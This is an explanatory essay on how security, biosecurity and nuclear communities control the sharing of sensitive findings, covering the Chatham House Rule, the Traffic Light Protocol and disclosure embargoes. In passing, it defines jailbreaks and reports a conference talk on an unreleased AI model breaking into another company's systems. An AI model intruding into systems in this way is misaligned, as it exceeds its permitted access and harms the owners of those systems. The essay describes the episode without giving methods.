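# How security communities govern the sharing of sensitive findings at conferences

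## What makes a finding sensitive, and what a sharing rule can control

A sensitive finding is a research result that could help someone do harm, such as an unfixed flaw in hospital software or a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Over several decades, specialists in computer security, biology and nuclear technology have worked out rules about what a speaker may reveal at a conference, who may listen, and what the listeners may do with the information afterwards. Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now produce sensitive findings too, and are still working out how to share them.

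### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that someone could abuse, such as a login page that accepts an empty password. An *exploit* is a working way to abuse it, such as a small program that finds these pages and logs in. A *patch* is the fix, in this case an update that makes the page reject empty passwords. The *vendor*, the maker of the product, normally has to write the patch, and then every customer has to install it, so a flaw can stay dangerous long after the patch exists.

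AI has near-equivalents. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, such as wording that leads a chatbot to answer a question about explosives it would otherwise refuse. A *universal* jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The model's *developer*, the company that makes it, can often do something about a jailbreak. A *dangerous-capability finding* is evidence that a model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as a test in which the model breaks into a simulated company network. But here the developer may have no flaw to patch, because the model is simply good at the task.

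Biologists use the term *dual-use research* for work that has a legitimate purpose but whose results someone could also use to cause harm. For example, a study of which mutations let an animal virus infect people helps those who watch for outbreaks, but it could also help someone start one.

The broadest term is *information hazard*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the information must be true, a false rumour about a bomb design does not count, even if it causes panic. Potential spread is enough, so the full genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an information hazard even while it is stored on only one laboratory's computer.

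That sequence is an example of what Bostrom calls a data hazard, where the danger lies in the specifics. Bostrom points out that even without specifics, showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to attempt it, which is an idea hazard. Attention hazards can arise even from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has a very large number of methods to choose from, most of them poor, and experts who publicly agree on the most damaging one help that person by narrowing the search.

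Secrecy can go wrong in a similar way. Bostrom argues that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the hidden information is valuable and try harder to find it. A conference that visibly closes a session therefore reveals something, though usually much less than the talk itself would.

Calling a result an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom's catalogue of these hazards is broad enough to include spoilers, and he expressly left aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of the same information.

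### Why anyone presents such a finding

If a result could help an attacker, the obvious course is to keep quiet about it. Researchers have at least four reasons not to.

One reason to share a finding is to warn people. They cannot defend a system against an attack they have never heard of, and attackers may already know about it. Black Hat, a large security conference held each August in Las Vegas, used this reasoning to sell its 2026 programme, promising attendees "advance intelligence on threats before they become widespread".

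Another reason to share a finding is to get the flaw repaired, since the person who finds it can seldom fix it and the vendor can. That alone mainly justifies a private message to the vendor, but a talk reaches the customers who have to install the patch, as well as other vendors whose products may share the flaw. A scheduled talk also gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry.

Sharing a finding also lets others check it. A claim that no outsider can examine may well be wrong, and a false alarm about a power grid or a vaccine does harm too. According to Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, the conference received thousands of submissions in 2026, a review board independent of the organisers examined each one for authenticity and relevance, and only a fraction reached the stage (Villamil, 2026, *Cybersecurity peer review powers Black Hat*). But review also spreads the finding, because every reviewer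 who reads a detailed submission becomes a *holder* of it, meaning a person or organisation that knows it before it is public.

The last reason is credit. Researchers build careers on being first, and a speaking slot at a conference that rejects most applicants is valuable. A researcher who withholds a finding for a year risks *rediscovery*, in which someone else finds the same thing independently, presents it and gets the recognition.

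These motives call for different kinds of openness. A warning has to reach many people but can leave out most of the detail, since a hospital can take a device off its network without knowing how the attack on it works. Repair requires all of the detail, but only a handful of people need it. Checking also requires the detail, and it should be done by someone with no stake in the answer. Credit requires a name and a date and in principle no technical content, though in practice colleagues are slow to credit work they cannot inspect. A rule that serves one of these purposes well can easily defeat another.

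### The meetings

Black Hat is the most commercial of the large security conferences. Black Hat (2025) reports that its event that year had 20,000 verified attendees, more than 100 research talks, called briefings, and more than 425 companies showing products. Anyone who pays the substantial registration fee can attend the briefings. The organisers also run separate one-day summits for particular groups, such as heads of security at large organisations.

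DEF CON takes place in the same city and month but has a very different character. According to Colston (2026), in *DEF CON*, it began in 1993 with 30 people in a hot tub and now draws around 30,000, including artists and military veterans as well as programmers. Its founder, Jeff Moss, calls it a "metaconference", a collection of smaller conferences inside a larger one. Government officials also attend, some as speakers, and attendees still play a game called "spot the fed". Visitors can buy a badge with cash at the door. *Press/Photos/Video restrictions*, an old post on the conference's forum from when attendance was nearer 10,000, describes the event as open to the public with admission and concludes, "If you are in a public place you are not private." However, DEF CON's policy programme, as described in its *Policy@DEFCON*, combines talks and daytime sessions with evening lounges that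 are off the record.

Talks at both conferences also reach people who are not in the room. Whittaker (2026), in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*, followed the August 2026 events from home and linked to YouTube recordings when the week had barely ended. In one of them, two OpenAI employees gave a technical account of how one of the company's unreleased models had broken into another AI company's systems.

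FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is a membership body that dates from 1990 and runs several conferences. Its members are the teams an organisation calls on when somebody attacks its computers. It has more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST announces 2026 cyber security conference trio* (2026). They range from national agencies to the security groups of Google, Airbus and Samsung (SecurityBrief UK, *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence*, 2026).

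FIRST's meetings differ in how open they are. The annual conference admits outsiders. Digital Watch's *37th annual FIRST conference* lists researchers and the wider security community among those welcome in Copenhagen in 2025. The smaller technical colloquia are usually more selective. FIRST's 2009 events page described them as a place for member teams to share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and securitymadein.lu's *FIRST Technical Colloquium* describes a 2018 colloquium in Osaka as open to members and invited guests. An exception was a colloquium Cisco hosted in Amsterdam that same year, which was free and open to all. The most restricted meeting is a technical one for national response teams, organised by Carnegie Mellon University. Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency, which sent a delegation, reported in *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference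 of FIRST* (2026) that this meeting was held for the 21st time alongside the 2026 conference in Denver.

Biosecurity has no single gathering on this scale. Diplomats and their scientific advisers meet in Geneva under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and non-governmental groups may follow the public sessions. Laboratory safety officers have their own professional conferences, which people in the field can register for. Discussions of a particular worrying result tend to happen in workshops small enough for the organisers to invite each participant by name.

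Nuclear security meetings are more formal still. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, holds a large nuclear security conference in Vienna every few years. Ministers, regulators and plant operators attend, and a government or invited organisation must nominate each participant. Professional societies run more accessible meetings on topics such as nuclear material accounting. Details of how guards protect a given site stay among people with security clearances.

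### Five things a rule can control

"Closed" and "open" are poor words for these differences. An off-the-record lounge at DEF CON and a members-only colloquium both count as closed, but they restrict different things. A sharing rule can act on five points:

- **Whose name goes with the finding.** Under the Chatham House Rule, listeners may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was there.
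- **Whom the listeners may tell next.** The Traffic Light Protocol does this with colour labels.
- **When the finding becomes public.** An embargo is an agreed period during which the holders keep it from the public.
- **Who is in the room.** A closed track is a set of conference sessions for admitted people only, usually without recording.
- **What the speaker leaves out.** Redaction means publishing a finding without the details that someone would need to repeat it.

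What makes a finding sensitive has little to do with what a sharing rule can control. Suppose a researcher, Ines, discovers that anyone on a hospital's network can change the dose on a certain brand of infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. She has a working exploit, and the vendor has no patch. She explains all of this to sixty people at a meeting.

Suppose the meeting has only the first kind of control, over names. One of the sixty listeners goes home and publishes a full description of the flaw, including the exploit, without mentioning Ines or anyone else who was present. The listener has followed the rule, which protects the speaker's identity but doesn't restrict sharing the finding. Ines is safe from an angry vendor, which may be what she wanted, but every hospital with those pumps is in more danger than before.

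Under the reverse rule, the listeners may tell no one outside their own organisations, but the public programme carries Ines's name and the title of her talk. If all sixty listeners comply, the exploit stays within their organisations. But outsiders now know which product to examine, which is an attention hazard, and they know who has the exploit. Having that information makes Ines a possible target, which Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard".

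An embargo alone delays publication but doesn't prevent people from sharing the finding privately. If the sixty agree that nothing becomes public for ninety days, one of them can still telephone a friend at another hospital, who tells two colleagues. By the fortieth day, several hundred people might know the finding without anyone having broken the agreement. Control over the room alone has a similar weakness, because it determines who hears Ines but doesn't limit what they do with the finding afterwards.

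Redaction can work in a completely open hall. Ines could give her talk under her own name, on a live stream, and leave out the exploit. The audience would still learn that such an attack is possible, and a capable engineer might work out the rest, so redaction protects against a data hazard better than an idea hazard. It does not depend on listeners keeping a promise, because they cannot pass on a detail they were never given. Limits on names, retelling or dates depend on every listener keeping a promise, and choosing the audience only reduces the number of people who have to.

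The five are logically independent, but in practice they reinforce each other. An embargo is more effective when the people bound by it also may not retell the finding, and sixty people whom the organisers know are easier to hold to a promise than 30,000 who paid cash. Every meeting sets all five, if only by default, and the combination can look odd. DEF CON, for example, lets anyone with an internet connection watch streamed talks about how to break into things, yet the media crew that Colston describes, whose documentary came out in August 2026, was the first since 2013 to get permission to film inside.

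## The Chatham House Rule: hiding who said it

The Royal Institute of International Affairs, a London think tank, is better known by the name of its building, Chatham House. Diplomats, officials and academics meet there to discuss foreign policy, and in 1927 the Institute devised a rule to let them talk more freely. Under the current wording, participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant.

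### The clause that disappeared

Listeners may now usually say where they heard the information, but an older clause of the rule forbade them to mention that it came from a meeting of the Institute. The Institute almost certainly dropped the clause in 2002, when The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists an update to the rule. The clause is still on the Institute's web page from 2001 (Chatham House, 2001), which survives because a New Zealand council attached a copy to a report, but it is missing from the wording Vegter quoted in June 2003. Vegter's post, *Chatham House Rule* (2003), on a forum about the origins of phrases, dates the removal to a revision in 1992, but the 2001 page mentions that revision and still has the clause.

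The older wording of the Rule is still in circulation. *The Chatham House Rule*, published by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, forbids participants to say that they received the information at that meeting. This helps protect a speaker who wants to stay anonymous, because a listener who says "I heard this at a workshop in Geneva last week" gives outsiders a short list of people to suspect.

### Stricter arrangements

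The Chatham House Rule lets people repeat what was said in a meeting, but not reveal who said it. IoD's *What does the Chatham House Rule actually mean*, written for company directors, calls it a common misconception that whatever is said in the room must stay there. That would be closer to *off the record*, which Chatham House's *Code of conduct* defines as information that nobody may use for publication. Chatham House offers that option when its own rule is not strict enough.

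Among journalists, *on background* usually means that a reporter may publish a remark and attribute it to a description agreed with the source, such as "a senior official at the health ministry". That description would breach the Chatham House Rule because it reveals the speaker's affiliation.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, and it can cover the content of a talk as well as the speaker's name. Someone who breaks an NDA may end up in court, whereas breaking the Chatham House Rule normally means only breaking a promise.

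### Why the rule does not contain a finding

The rule removes one of a speaker's main reasons to keep quiet, while letting listeners use everything they hear. This works well for opinions and admissions. Suppose an engineer from the company that makes Ines's infusion pumps admits that it has known about the flaw for a year. Hospitals can act on that without knowing who the engineer is, and the engineer keeps the job.

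The Chatham House Rule is a poor fit for a sensitive finding such as Ines's exploit, because it lets listeners pass on the dangerous part. It may even increase the risk, since people who feel safe tend to go into more detail, and a speaker who mistakes the rule for a promise of secrecy may hold nothing back.

A 2025 case shows how widely content can spread under the rule. The hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones attended a technology conference with about forty guests and described it publicly about two weeks later, saying "Chatham House rules so we can talk about the content" (Ground News, *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division*). In a CNBC interview covered by Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025), he said that all four AI developers on a panel had accepted that there was a 10% chance of AI destroying half of humanity within 20 years.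 The following month, Jones (2025) added in *I’ve Spent My Life Measuring Risk* that one AI modeller had said AI without guardrails would make it "infinitely easier to weaponize a viral epidemic".

Jones repeated the modeller's remark about viruses without naming anyone. The remark was only an opinion, but the rule would also have let Jones repeat a method if the modeller had described one.

The word "use" also covers more than repeating information. In May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, told guests at a London dinner, including hedge funds, that the bank would buy bonds slightly faster in May and June, ahead of the quiet summer weeks. A spokesman quoted in ForexLive's *Traders pissed off as Coeure ECB speech delivered in private* (2015) described it as a speech under the Chatham House Rule. The bank had meant to publish the text that evening,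 but an internal error delayed it until morning. The euro fell sharply and stock and bond prices jumped when the text appeared, according to O'Donnell's Reuters report, *European watchdog challenges ECB for telling plans over dinner*.

The guests therefore had a night's head start. The rule did not stop them from trading on what they had heard, though financial law might have. Nobody has established whether any of them did. In its defence, the ECB (2015) pointed out that its published figures already showed that buying had risen from between 9 and 12 billion euros a week in April to 13.7 billion in early May. That is a fair point, but the size of the market's reaction suggests that many investors had not worked this out from the figures.

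### The small room

Hiding a speaker's name protects them only if several people could plausibly have made the remark. Suppose Ines speaks at a meeting with eleven others, and everyone in the field knows that only she has been testing these pumps. A listener who repeats her finding and says it came from that meeting has in effect named her.

Under the Institute's guidance, as reproduced in the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), participants should do nothing to identify who said what, "either explicitly or implicitly". On a strict reading, Ines's eleven listeners must therefore keep the finding to themselves, or at least remove whatever points to her. So in a small enough room the rule does restrict content, but only as a side effect of protecting Ines, not to protect the hospitals. The restriction is also unreliable, because it no longer applies if a second person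 in the room could have known the same thing.

The rule also requires listeners to guess what outsiders already know. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, guessed wrong after one event. He writes in *On the Chatham House Rule* that he told an acquaintance "someone" had given an interesting talk on a certain subject. The acquaintance had seen that talk before and knew at once who the speaker was.

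Jones's conference has the same weakness. In a 2026 retelling of what appears to be the same event, AdvisorAnalyst's *Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Market Bubbles* says that the 35 to 40 guests included one modeller from each of the four largest AI companies. That detail cuts the possible speakers from about forty to four and comes close to revealing their affiliations, which the rule forbids. Because all four reportedly agreed with the proposition about AI killing half of humanity, anyone who identifies them also learns what each of them thought. The other guests are better hidden. In the unofficial transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*, Jones says the vast majority of the room disagreed, which tells an outsider little about any one of them.

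### Lists of attendees

The ban on revealing "any other participant" means nobody should publish the attendance list or pass it to people who were not there. The guidance allows for the fact that organisers sometimes have to name speakers to advertise a meeting. If the public programme lists Ines as giving a talk on infusion pumps, the rule can still protect the discussion afterwards, but it can do very little to hide who gave the talk.

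Garrabrant found keeping attendance secret the hardest part of the rule, and admitted breaking it many times. Before one event, he forwarded the organisers' email, which showed every participant's address, to his wife so she would know what he needed to pack. After another, she found a printed list of participants in his luggage. Many people he asked at such events did not know that the rule covered attendance.

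These slips were harmless, but Garrabrant concludes from them that a clause people can hardly keep makes them careless about the rest of the rule. He proposes keeping attendance secret only for those who ask, and expects that very few would. One commenter on his post suggested dropping secrecy about attendance altogether and banning only the attribution of remarks.

Either change would suit an ordinary research workshop, but it is less clear that either would suit a meeting about sensitive findings, where a thief could use the attendee list to decide whose laptop to steal. Asking people to opt in is a particular problem at such a meeting, because the few who do show everyone else present that they have something to protect. Garrabrant concedes that this could do some harm.

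### Recordings and automatic note-takers

When the Institute wrote the rule, a breach generally required someone to talk, either deliberately or carelessly. Automatic note-takers have changed that, because they join a video call or listen through a laptop and produce a transcript, often with the speaker's name beside each remark.

The rule forbids revealing this information but does not mention recording it, so a participant who switches on a note-taking program has not clearly broken the rule. But the transcript may sit on the supplier's servers, and some programs automatically send it to everyone on the calendar invitation, including people who did not attend. Deleting the names afterwards may not hide who spoke, because colleagues can often recognise a person from a turn of phrase or a story about a former job.

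Even before these tools existed, the rule could easily be broken by accident. Dutton (2018), in *The Chatham House Rule Should be the Exception*, recalls chairing a meeting under the rule with the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner, the official responsible for privacy. His team was recording the meeting for a discussion paper, and at the break he learned that they were also broadcasting it live on the web. The Commissioner laughed, but the same mistake could be serious for a speaker who had just described an unpatched flaw.

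Organisers who rely on the Chatham House Rule now also need a rule about devices. The simplest is a ban on recording, which Skytalks, a series of talks for hackers, strictly enforces. Dutton instead prefers to tell everyone that he is recording, promise no confidentiality, and ask people to approve any quotation before it is published. This approach is honest, but few people would disclose a sensitive finding on those terms.

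### Enforcement

The Institute can punish people who break the rule on its own premises. Under its code of conduct, senior staff review a complaint and may send a warning letter. In serious cases the chief executive can end a membership immediately, and the Institute may refuse to have a non-member back. It accepts no responsibility for breaches at other organisations' events, where most people encounter the rule. Many of those organisers cannot impose a penalty, and the rule there depends on "being seen as morally binding", as Chatham House put it in 2001.

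Exclusion is a real threat to someone who wants another invitation, which in a small field may be nearly everyone, but it means little to a person who came once. Breaches are also hard to pursue. A speaker who complains about being exposed confirms the attribution, and with forty people in the room it may be impossible to tell who talked. This may be why the breaches people describe in public tend to be their own accidents, like Garrabrant's and Dutton's.

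Much of the trouble starts earlier, when people agree to the rule without knowing what it requires. The Institute tells organisers not to assume that participants understand the rule, and to read it out in full or send it in advance. In one of Garrabrant's cases, the only notice was a line in a linked document saying that the rule applied, without explaining it.

### Who uses it, and the complaint about accountability

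AI safety researchers have used the rule for years. A commenter on Garrabrant's post cites the Beneficial AI workshop run by the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI) and the annual workshops of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Policy workshops on biosecurity and nuclear weapons commonly use it too, as do the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival nuclear powers since 1957. The rule suits these meetings when they discuss judgements, such as whether an inspection regime works, but would be wrong for a session on how to defeat inspections.

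Critics object that the rule lets powerful people avoid answering for what they say. The Bilderberg Meeting, an annual gathering of politicians and executives, has drawn this complaint for years. After Cœuré's speech, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, raised the related problem of who gets to hear. Her *Speech delivered by a member of the ECB Executive Board* (2015) concerned the apparent disclosure of potentially market-sensitive information to "a limited audience". Dutton objects partly on grounds of evidence, because when a remark has a name attached, others can check it with the speaker and ask questions. He also suspects that many organisers invoke the rule mainly to make a meeting sound important.

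Defenders of the rule usually reply that speakers would say less without it, so the public would learn less. RFF, an American environmental research institute, justifies the rule in *Chatham House Rule* by saying that it lets groups hear more candid information. Dutton accepts that some people cannot speak publicly because of their position, and would keep the rule for them.

The reply is weak for Cœuré, who was describing his institution's plans in a speech that the bank meant to publish under his name. It is much stronger for an employee whose honest view would embarrass an employer. According to AdvisorAnalyst, when someone asked the modellers at Jones's conference how they expected AI safety to be resolved, the consensus was that people would act "when 50 or 100 million people die in an accident". Few company employees seem likely to say that on stage under their own names. But the critics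 have a point here too, because nobody who heard Jones repeat it could ask the four companies whether they agreed.

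## The Traffic Light Protocol: limiting who may pass it on

Under the Chatham House Rule, Ines's sixty listeners may repeat her exploit to anyone, as long as they don't reveal who described it. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) instead limits how widely recipients may share information. Whoever supplies the information sets the limit by giving it a colour label.

Kopriva (2022) points out in *TLP 2.0 is here* that organisations classify information in different and sometimes incompatible ways, which makes it hard to share anything sensitive quickly with outsiders. Security teams therefore want a common set of labels.

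### From a British agency to a common standard

TLP came from the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a British government body that worked to protect essential services from electronic attack. Most accounts place its origin in the early 2000s, though Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* gives 1999. By the end of the 2000s, it had spread well beyond Britain. *ISTLP* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted it for Trusted Introducer, a European network that accredits incident response teams. That version had four colours (red, amber, green and white) and covered meetings, email, telephone calls and faxes.

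FIRST, the membership body for response teams, set out to agree on one set of definitions. According to FIRST, its working group produced a draft at the 2016 conference in Seoul. Version 1.0 came out that August. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022 and fully replaced the old one at the start of 2023. It renamed WHITE to CLEAR and added a stricter form of AMBER.

Version 2.0 still appears to be in force. In 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed it as current in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and so did Bangladesh's national response team, which reproduces the guidance from FIRST.

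### One warning under each label

Suppose one of Ines's listeners is Tomas, who runs computer security for a hospital. His team also protects the networks of two small clinics. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines an organisation's "clients" as people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from it, so the clinics are the hospital's clients. The label on Ines's warning determines whom Tomas may tell.

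| Label | How far the information may go | Whom Tomas may tell about the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | Nobody who was not in the room |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation, for those who need to know | The engineers who maintain the hospital's pumps |
| AMBER | The organisation and its clients, for those who need to know | Those engineers, and whoever manages the pumps at the two clinics |
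| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Security staff at other hospitals, for example on a members-only mailing list |
| CLEAR | No limit | Patients, journalists and anyone else |

RED is the only label for which FIRST explains what to do in a meeting, and it limits the information to those present. An attendee may not even brief a colleague who stepped out for a phone call. Under the other labels, attendees may repeat what they heard to the same people who could receive it in writing.

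FIRST requires a label on every page of a document and, in an email, directly before the sensitive text. A talk has no pages to label, but a speaker can do the equivalent by announcing the label before the sensitive part and saying when that part ends.

Under AMBER, Tomas may not report the flaw to the pumps' manufacturer, which is best placed to fix it, because the company is neither part of the hospital nor its client. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has a similar rule for its own warnings. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, recipients may not pass AMBER information even to a critical supplier unless a contract commits both sides to the agency's conditions. Ines should therefore tell the manufacturer herself or give her listeners permission to do so.

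### Who chooses the label, and what force it has

The source chooses the label, and FIRST requires the source to ensure that recipients understand and can follow it. The source can also add restrictions, such as an embargo until a certain date. If Tomas thinks Ines has been too cautious, he cannot relabel her warning, and he needs her explicit permission to share it more widely.

FIRST says TLP is "not a formal classification scheme". Unlike state secrecy laws, a TLP label does not by itself make disclosure a crime. FIRST also does not intend the labels to affect freedom of information laws, so a public hospital that receives an AMBER email might still have to release it to a journalist who requests it.

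Groups can give the labels more force by agreement. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share warnings about attacks, has written TLP into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. *Network Security Information Exchange*, a guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes small confidential groups of telecoms companies and officials. Most of these groups required member organisations to sign an NDA, and a Swiss group could expel those who broke it. If Tomas ignored a label at an ordinary conference, he would mainly risk Ines's goodwill, but in such a group he would risk his hospital's membership and perhaps a lawsuit.

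### What recipients may do with the information

TLP limits sharing but not use. Suppose Ines also reveals the internet address from which someone is attacking the pumps. Under RED, Tomas may tell nobody, but he can still block the address on his hospital's firewall. The attacker may notice the block and switch to another address before anyone has traced the first.

The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) deals with this problem by using the same colours to show what recipients may do with information. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* (2022) explains the colours in terms of the acceptable risk of alerting the attacker. In ANSSI's version, PAP:GREEN lets Tomas block the address. PAP:AMBER lets him search his systems for it and set up an alarm, but not block it. Under PAP:RED, he may work with it only on equipment kept separate from the hospital's live systems.

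A source can combine the two protocols freely. A warning marked TLP:GREEN and PAP:AMBER would let security staff at many hospitals look for the attacker, as long as they did nothing the attacker might notice. ANSSI encourages its partners to add a PAP label or explain any limits on use, because a TLP label doesn't specify how recipients may use the information.

### An undefined community, and an order without a reason

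How far GREEN information may spread depends on what counts as the recipient's community. If the source does not say, under version 2.0 recipients should assume "the cybersecurity/defense community". This default suits Ines poorly because it covers a huge number of strangers, including many DEF CON attendees, yet arguably leaves out the equipment manager at another hospital, who has no security role but is the person who could unplug the pumps. Ines can avoid both problems by saying which community she means.

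RED causes a different problem, because a recipient may know of a danger but not be allowed to explain it. If Tomas wants the pumps off the network tonight, he needs help from ward staff, who will ask why. TLP does not forbid him to act, so he can give the order and withhold the reason if he is senior enough for people to obey. The groups in ENISA's guide avoid some of this problem by requiring members to have the authority to order security improvements. But an order that singles out one brand of pump the day after a security meeting still reveals a good deal about the finding.

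Before he leaves the meeting, Tomas would do better to ask Ines whether he may tell a few named colleagues. She could also issue a second warning under a less restrictive label, telling hospitals to disconnect the pumps without describing the attack. FIRST intends RED for information that people cannot act on effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved. It is therefore probably the wrong label for a speaker who wants sixty hospitals to act by morning.

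### Marked text in an AI service

Suppose Tomas receives a long AMBER report on the pumps and pastes it into a chatbot for a summary. Neither FIRST's standard nor ANSSI's guidance mentions AI services. On a strict reading he has broken the rule, because the company that runs the model is neither part of his hospital nor one of its clients. But the hospital's email supplier may store the same report, and few people would say that breaks the rule.

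The sensible test is probably whether the supplier has promised to keep the text confidential and can do so. ANSSI applies a similar test to older tools. It allows recipients to use material marked both TLP:AMBER and PAP:AMBER for detection on cloud systems if the contract gives them exclusive control of their data. It does not allow them to submit PAP:AMBER material to online analysis services that might share it.

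A large test in 2026 gives reason to doubt some AI companies' promises. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the industrial security company Dragos planted fake secrets in two million prompts and found breaches at three companies that run AI models for customers. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos sent the prompts between July and November, with unique web links and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts in them. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone tried to use it, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

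Attackers were stealing prompts from all three providers, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. At the other two, some of the stolen prompts were sent with a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them. Moore said such a setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

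Other prompts leaked without a break-in. KBY Technologies reports that a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, received test prompts from July to October and opened the secret links in over half of them. Among the prompts whose settings prohibited data collection or retention, it opened the links in about two-thirds. Someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and within two minutes people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on six devices.

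Dragos had sent many of its prompts through intermediaries. These pass prompts on to other companies, so a customer may not know who receives the text. OpenRouter, one such intermediary, said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 of its connections to particular models, some as a precaution. It said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

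The test used bait rather than TLP-marked reports, and it does not show how often the largest AI developers lose the text that customers send them directly. It may also understate the problem, because it detects only people who use the bait. Someone who stole Tomas's report and only read it would go undetected. Ines can remove the doubt by adding a restriction against putting her report into any outside AI service. Tomas could still summarise it with a model that runs on the hospital's own computers.

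### Labelling a meeting

FIRST prints a TLP label beside talks in its conference programmes, so listeners know in advance what they may repeat. Smaller groups often label the whole meeting. ENISA's guide says that everyone should know from the start if a meeting is AMBER, and that the organisers should encourage members to share more sensitive items by declaring them RED.

Leaving out the label can stop information from being shared. A Dutch participant told ENISA that when nobody says what listeners may do with information, many treat it as RED, and "it will be buried". If Ines forgot to label her talk, some cautious listeners might never warn their own hospitals, while less cautious ones might tell their friends.

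RED also doesn't limit the size of the audience. Ines could give a RED talk to a thousand people, and the label would only forbid them to pass on the exploit. The 2009 rules for Trusted Introducer teams therefore required guests and visiting speakers to leave before anyone discussed RED information. FS-ISAC requires the source of RED information to specify its audience.

### Whether recipients obey

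There is little systematic evidence on how often people respect the labels. Most breaches would be hard to count, since telling a friend at another hospital in private leaves no record. Most known breaches involve documents that reached journalists.

In August 2016 the FBI sent out an alert marked AMBER about hackers who had targeted US state election systems. Yahoo News reported its contents eleven days later. In July 2017 the New York Times obtained a joint report by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, also marked AMBER, on attacks against companies that run nuclear power stations. The newspaper presented the colour as a rating of the threat, when it was an instruction about who could read the document.

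Both alerts had gone to many organisations, and AMBER allowed each recipient to pass them to any colleague or client who needed to know. A reporter needed only one of those people to talk. These cases are much weaker evidence about RED information shared among a dozen people who know each other, where a leak would be easier to trace and might be less likely to make the news.

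## Embargoes: agreeing when a finding becomes public

A TLP label specifies whom Tomas may warn about the infusion pumps, but it has no end date. Ines wants the flaw to become public eventually, so that every hospital hears about it and she can give her talk. An embargo sets the date of publication. It is normally part of *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed time.

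### From private report to conference talk

Ines first writes privately to the pumps' manufacturer, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the attack. If the company does not answer, she can contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors and helps them and the researchers agree on a publication date.

A good vendor replies to a vulnerability report at once, even if it has no news yet. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the PHP programming language, advises volunteers to send a short acknowledgement and promise only a timetable they can keep. It also warns them that private security advisories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, have no field for an embargo date. The maintainer and the person reporting the flaw have to agree on the date themselves,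 preferably in writing.

The engineers then confirm the flaw and write a patch. Somebody reserves a CVE number, its entry number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw.

Next, the manufacturer has to tell any other companies whose pumps contain the same faulty software. They need the patch before the announcement, or the announcement will expose their customers to attack. This step protects the most patients, but it also adds the most people who know about the flaw, and any of them could leak it.

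On the agreed day, the manufacturer publishes the patch and a description of the flaw. Ines may hold back her exploit for a few more weeks while hospitals install the patch, and then present everything at a conference. Holders usually also agree that they may publish early if the flaw leaks or somebody starts using it.

### Time limits

CERT/CC has for years normally published findings 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, as Schneier explains in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). The 90-day limit was still in use in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with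 deadlines of 28 January 2027.

Suppose Ines reports the pump flaw on 1 May. CERT/CC would publish on 15 June. Under Project Zero's policy, an unpatched flaw would become public on 30 July, just before Black Hat. But if the manufacturer released a patch on 20 July, the details would stay private until 19 August, so Ines would have to miss the conference or give a vaguer talk.

The linux-distros mailing list has a much shorter limit, traditionally 14 days at most. Its members package the Linux operating system for users, so they mainly need time to prepare and test a fix that somebody else has written. The period begins when the finder contacts the list, so contacting it before a fix exists is too early.

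These limits are policies, not laws. They work because the finder can publish without the vendor's consent.

### A talk as a deadline and a hint

A conference date is harder to move than a date set by email, so a slow manufacturer has good reason to finish its patch once Black Hat has listed a researcher's talk in its programme. Some companies respond with legal threats instead of a patch.

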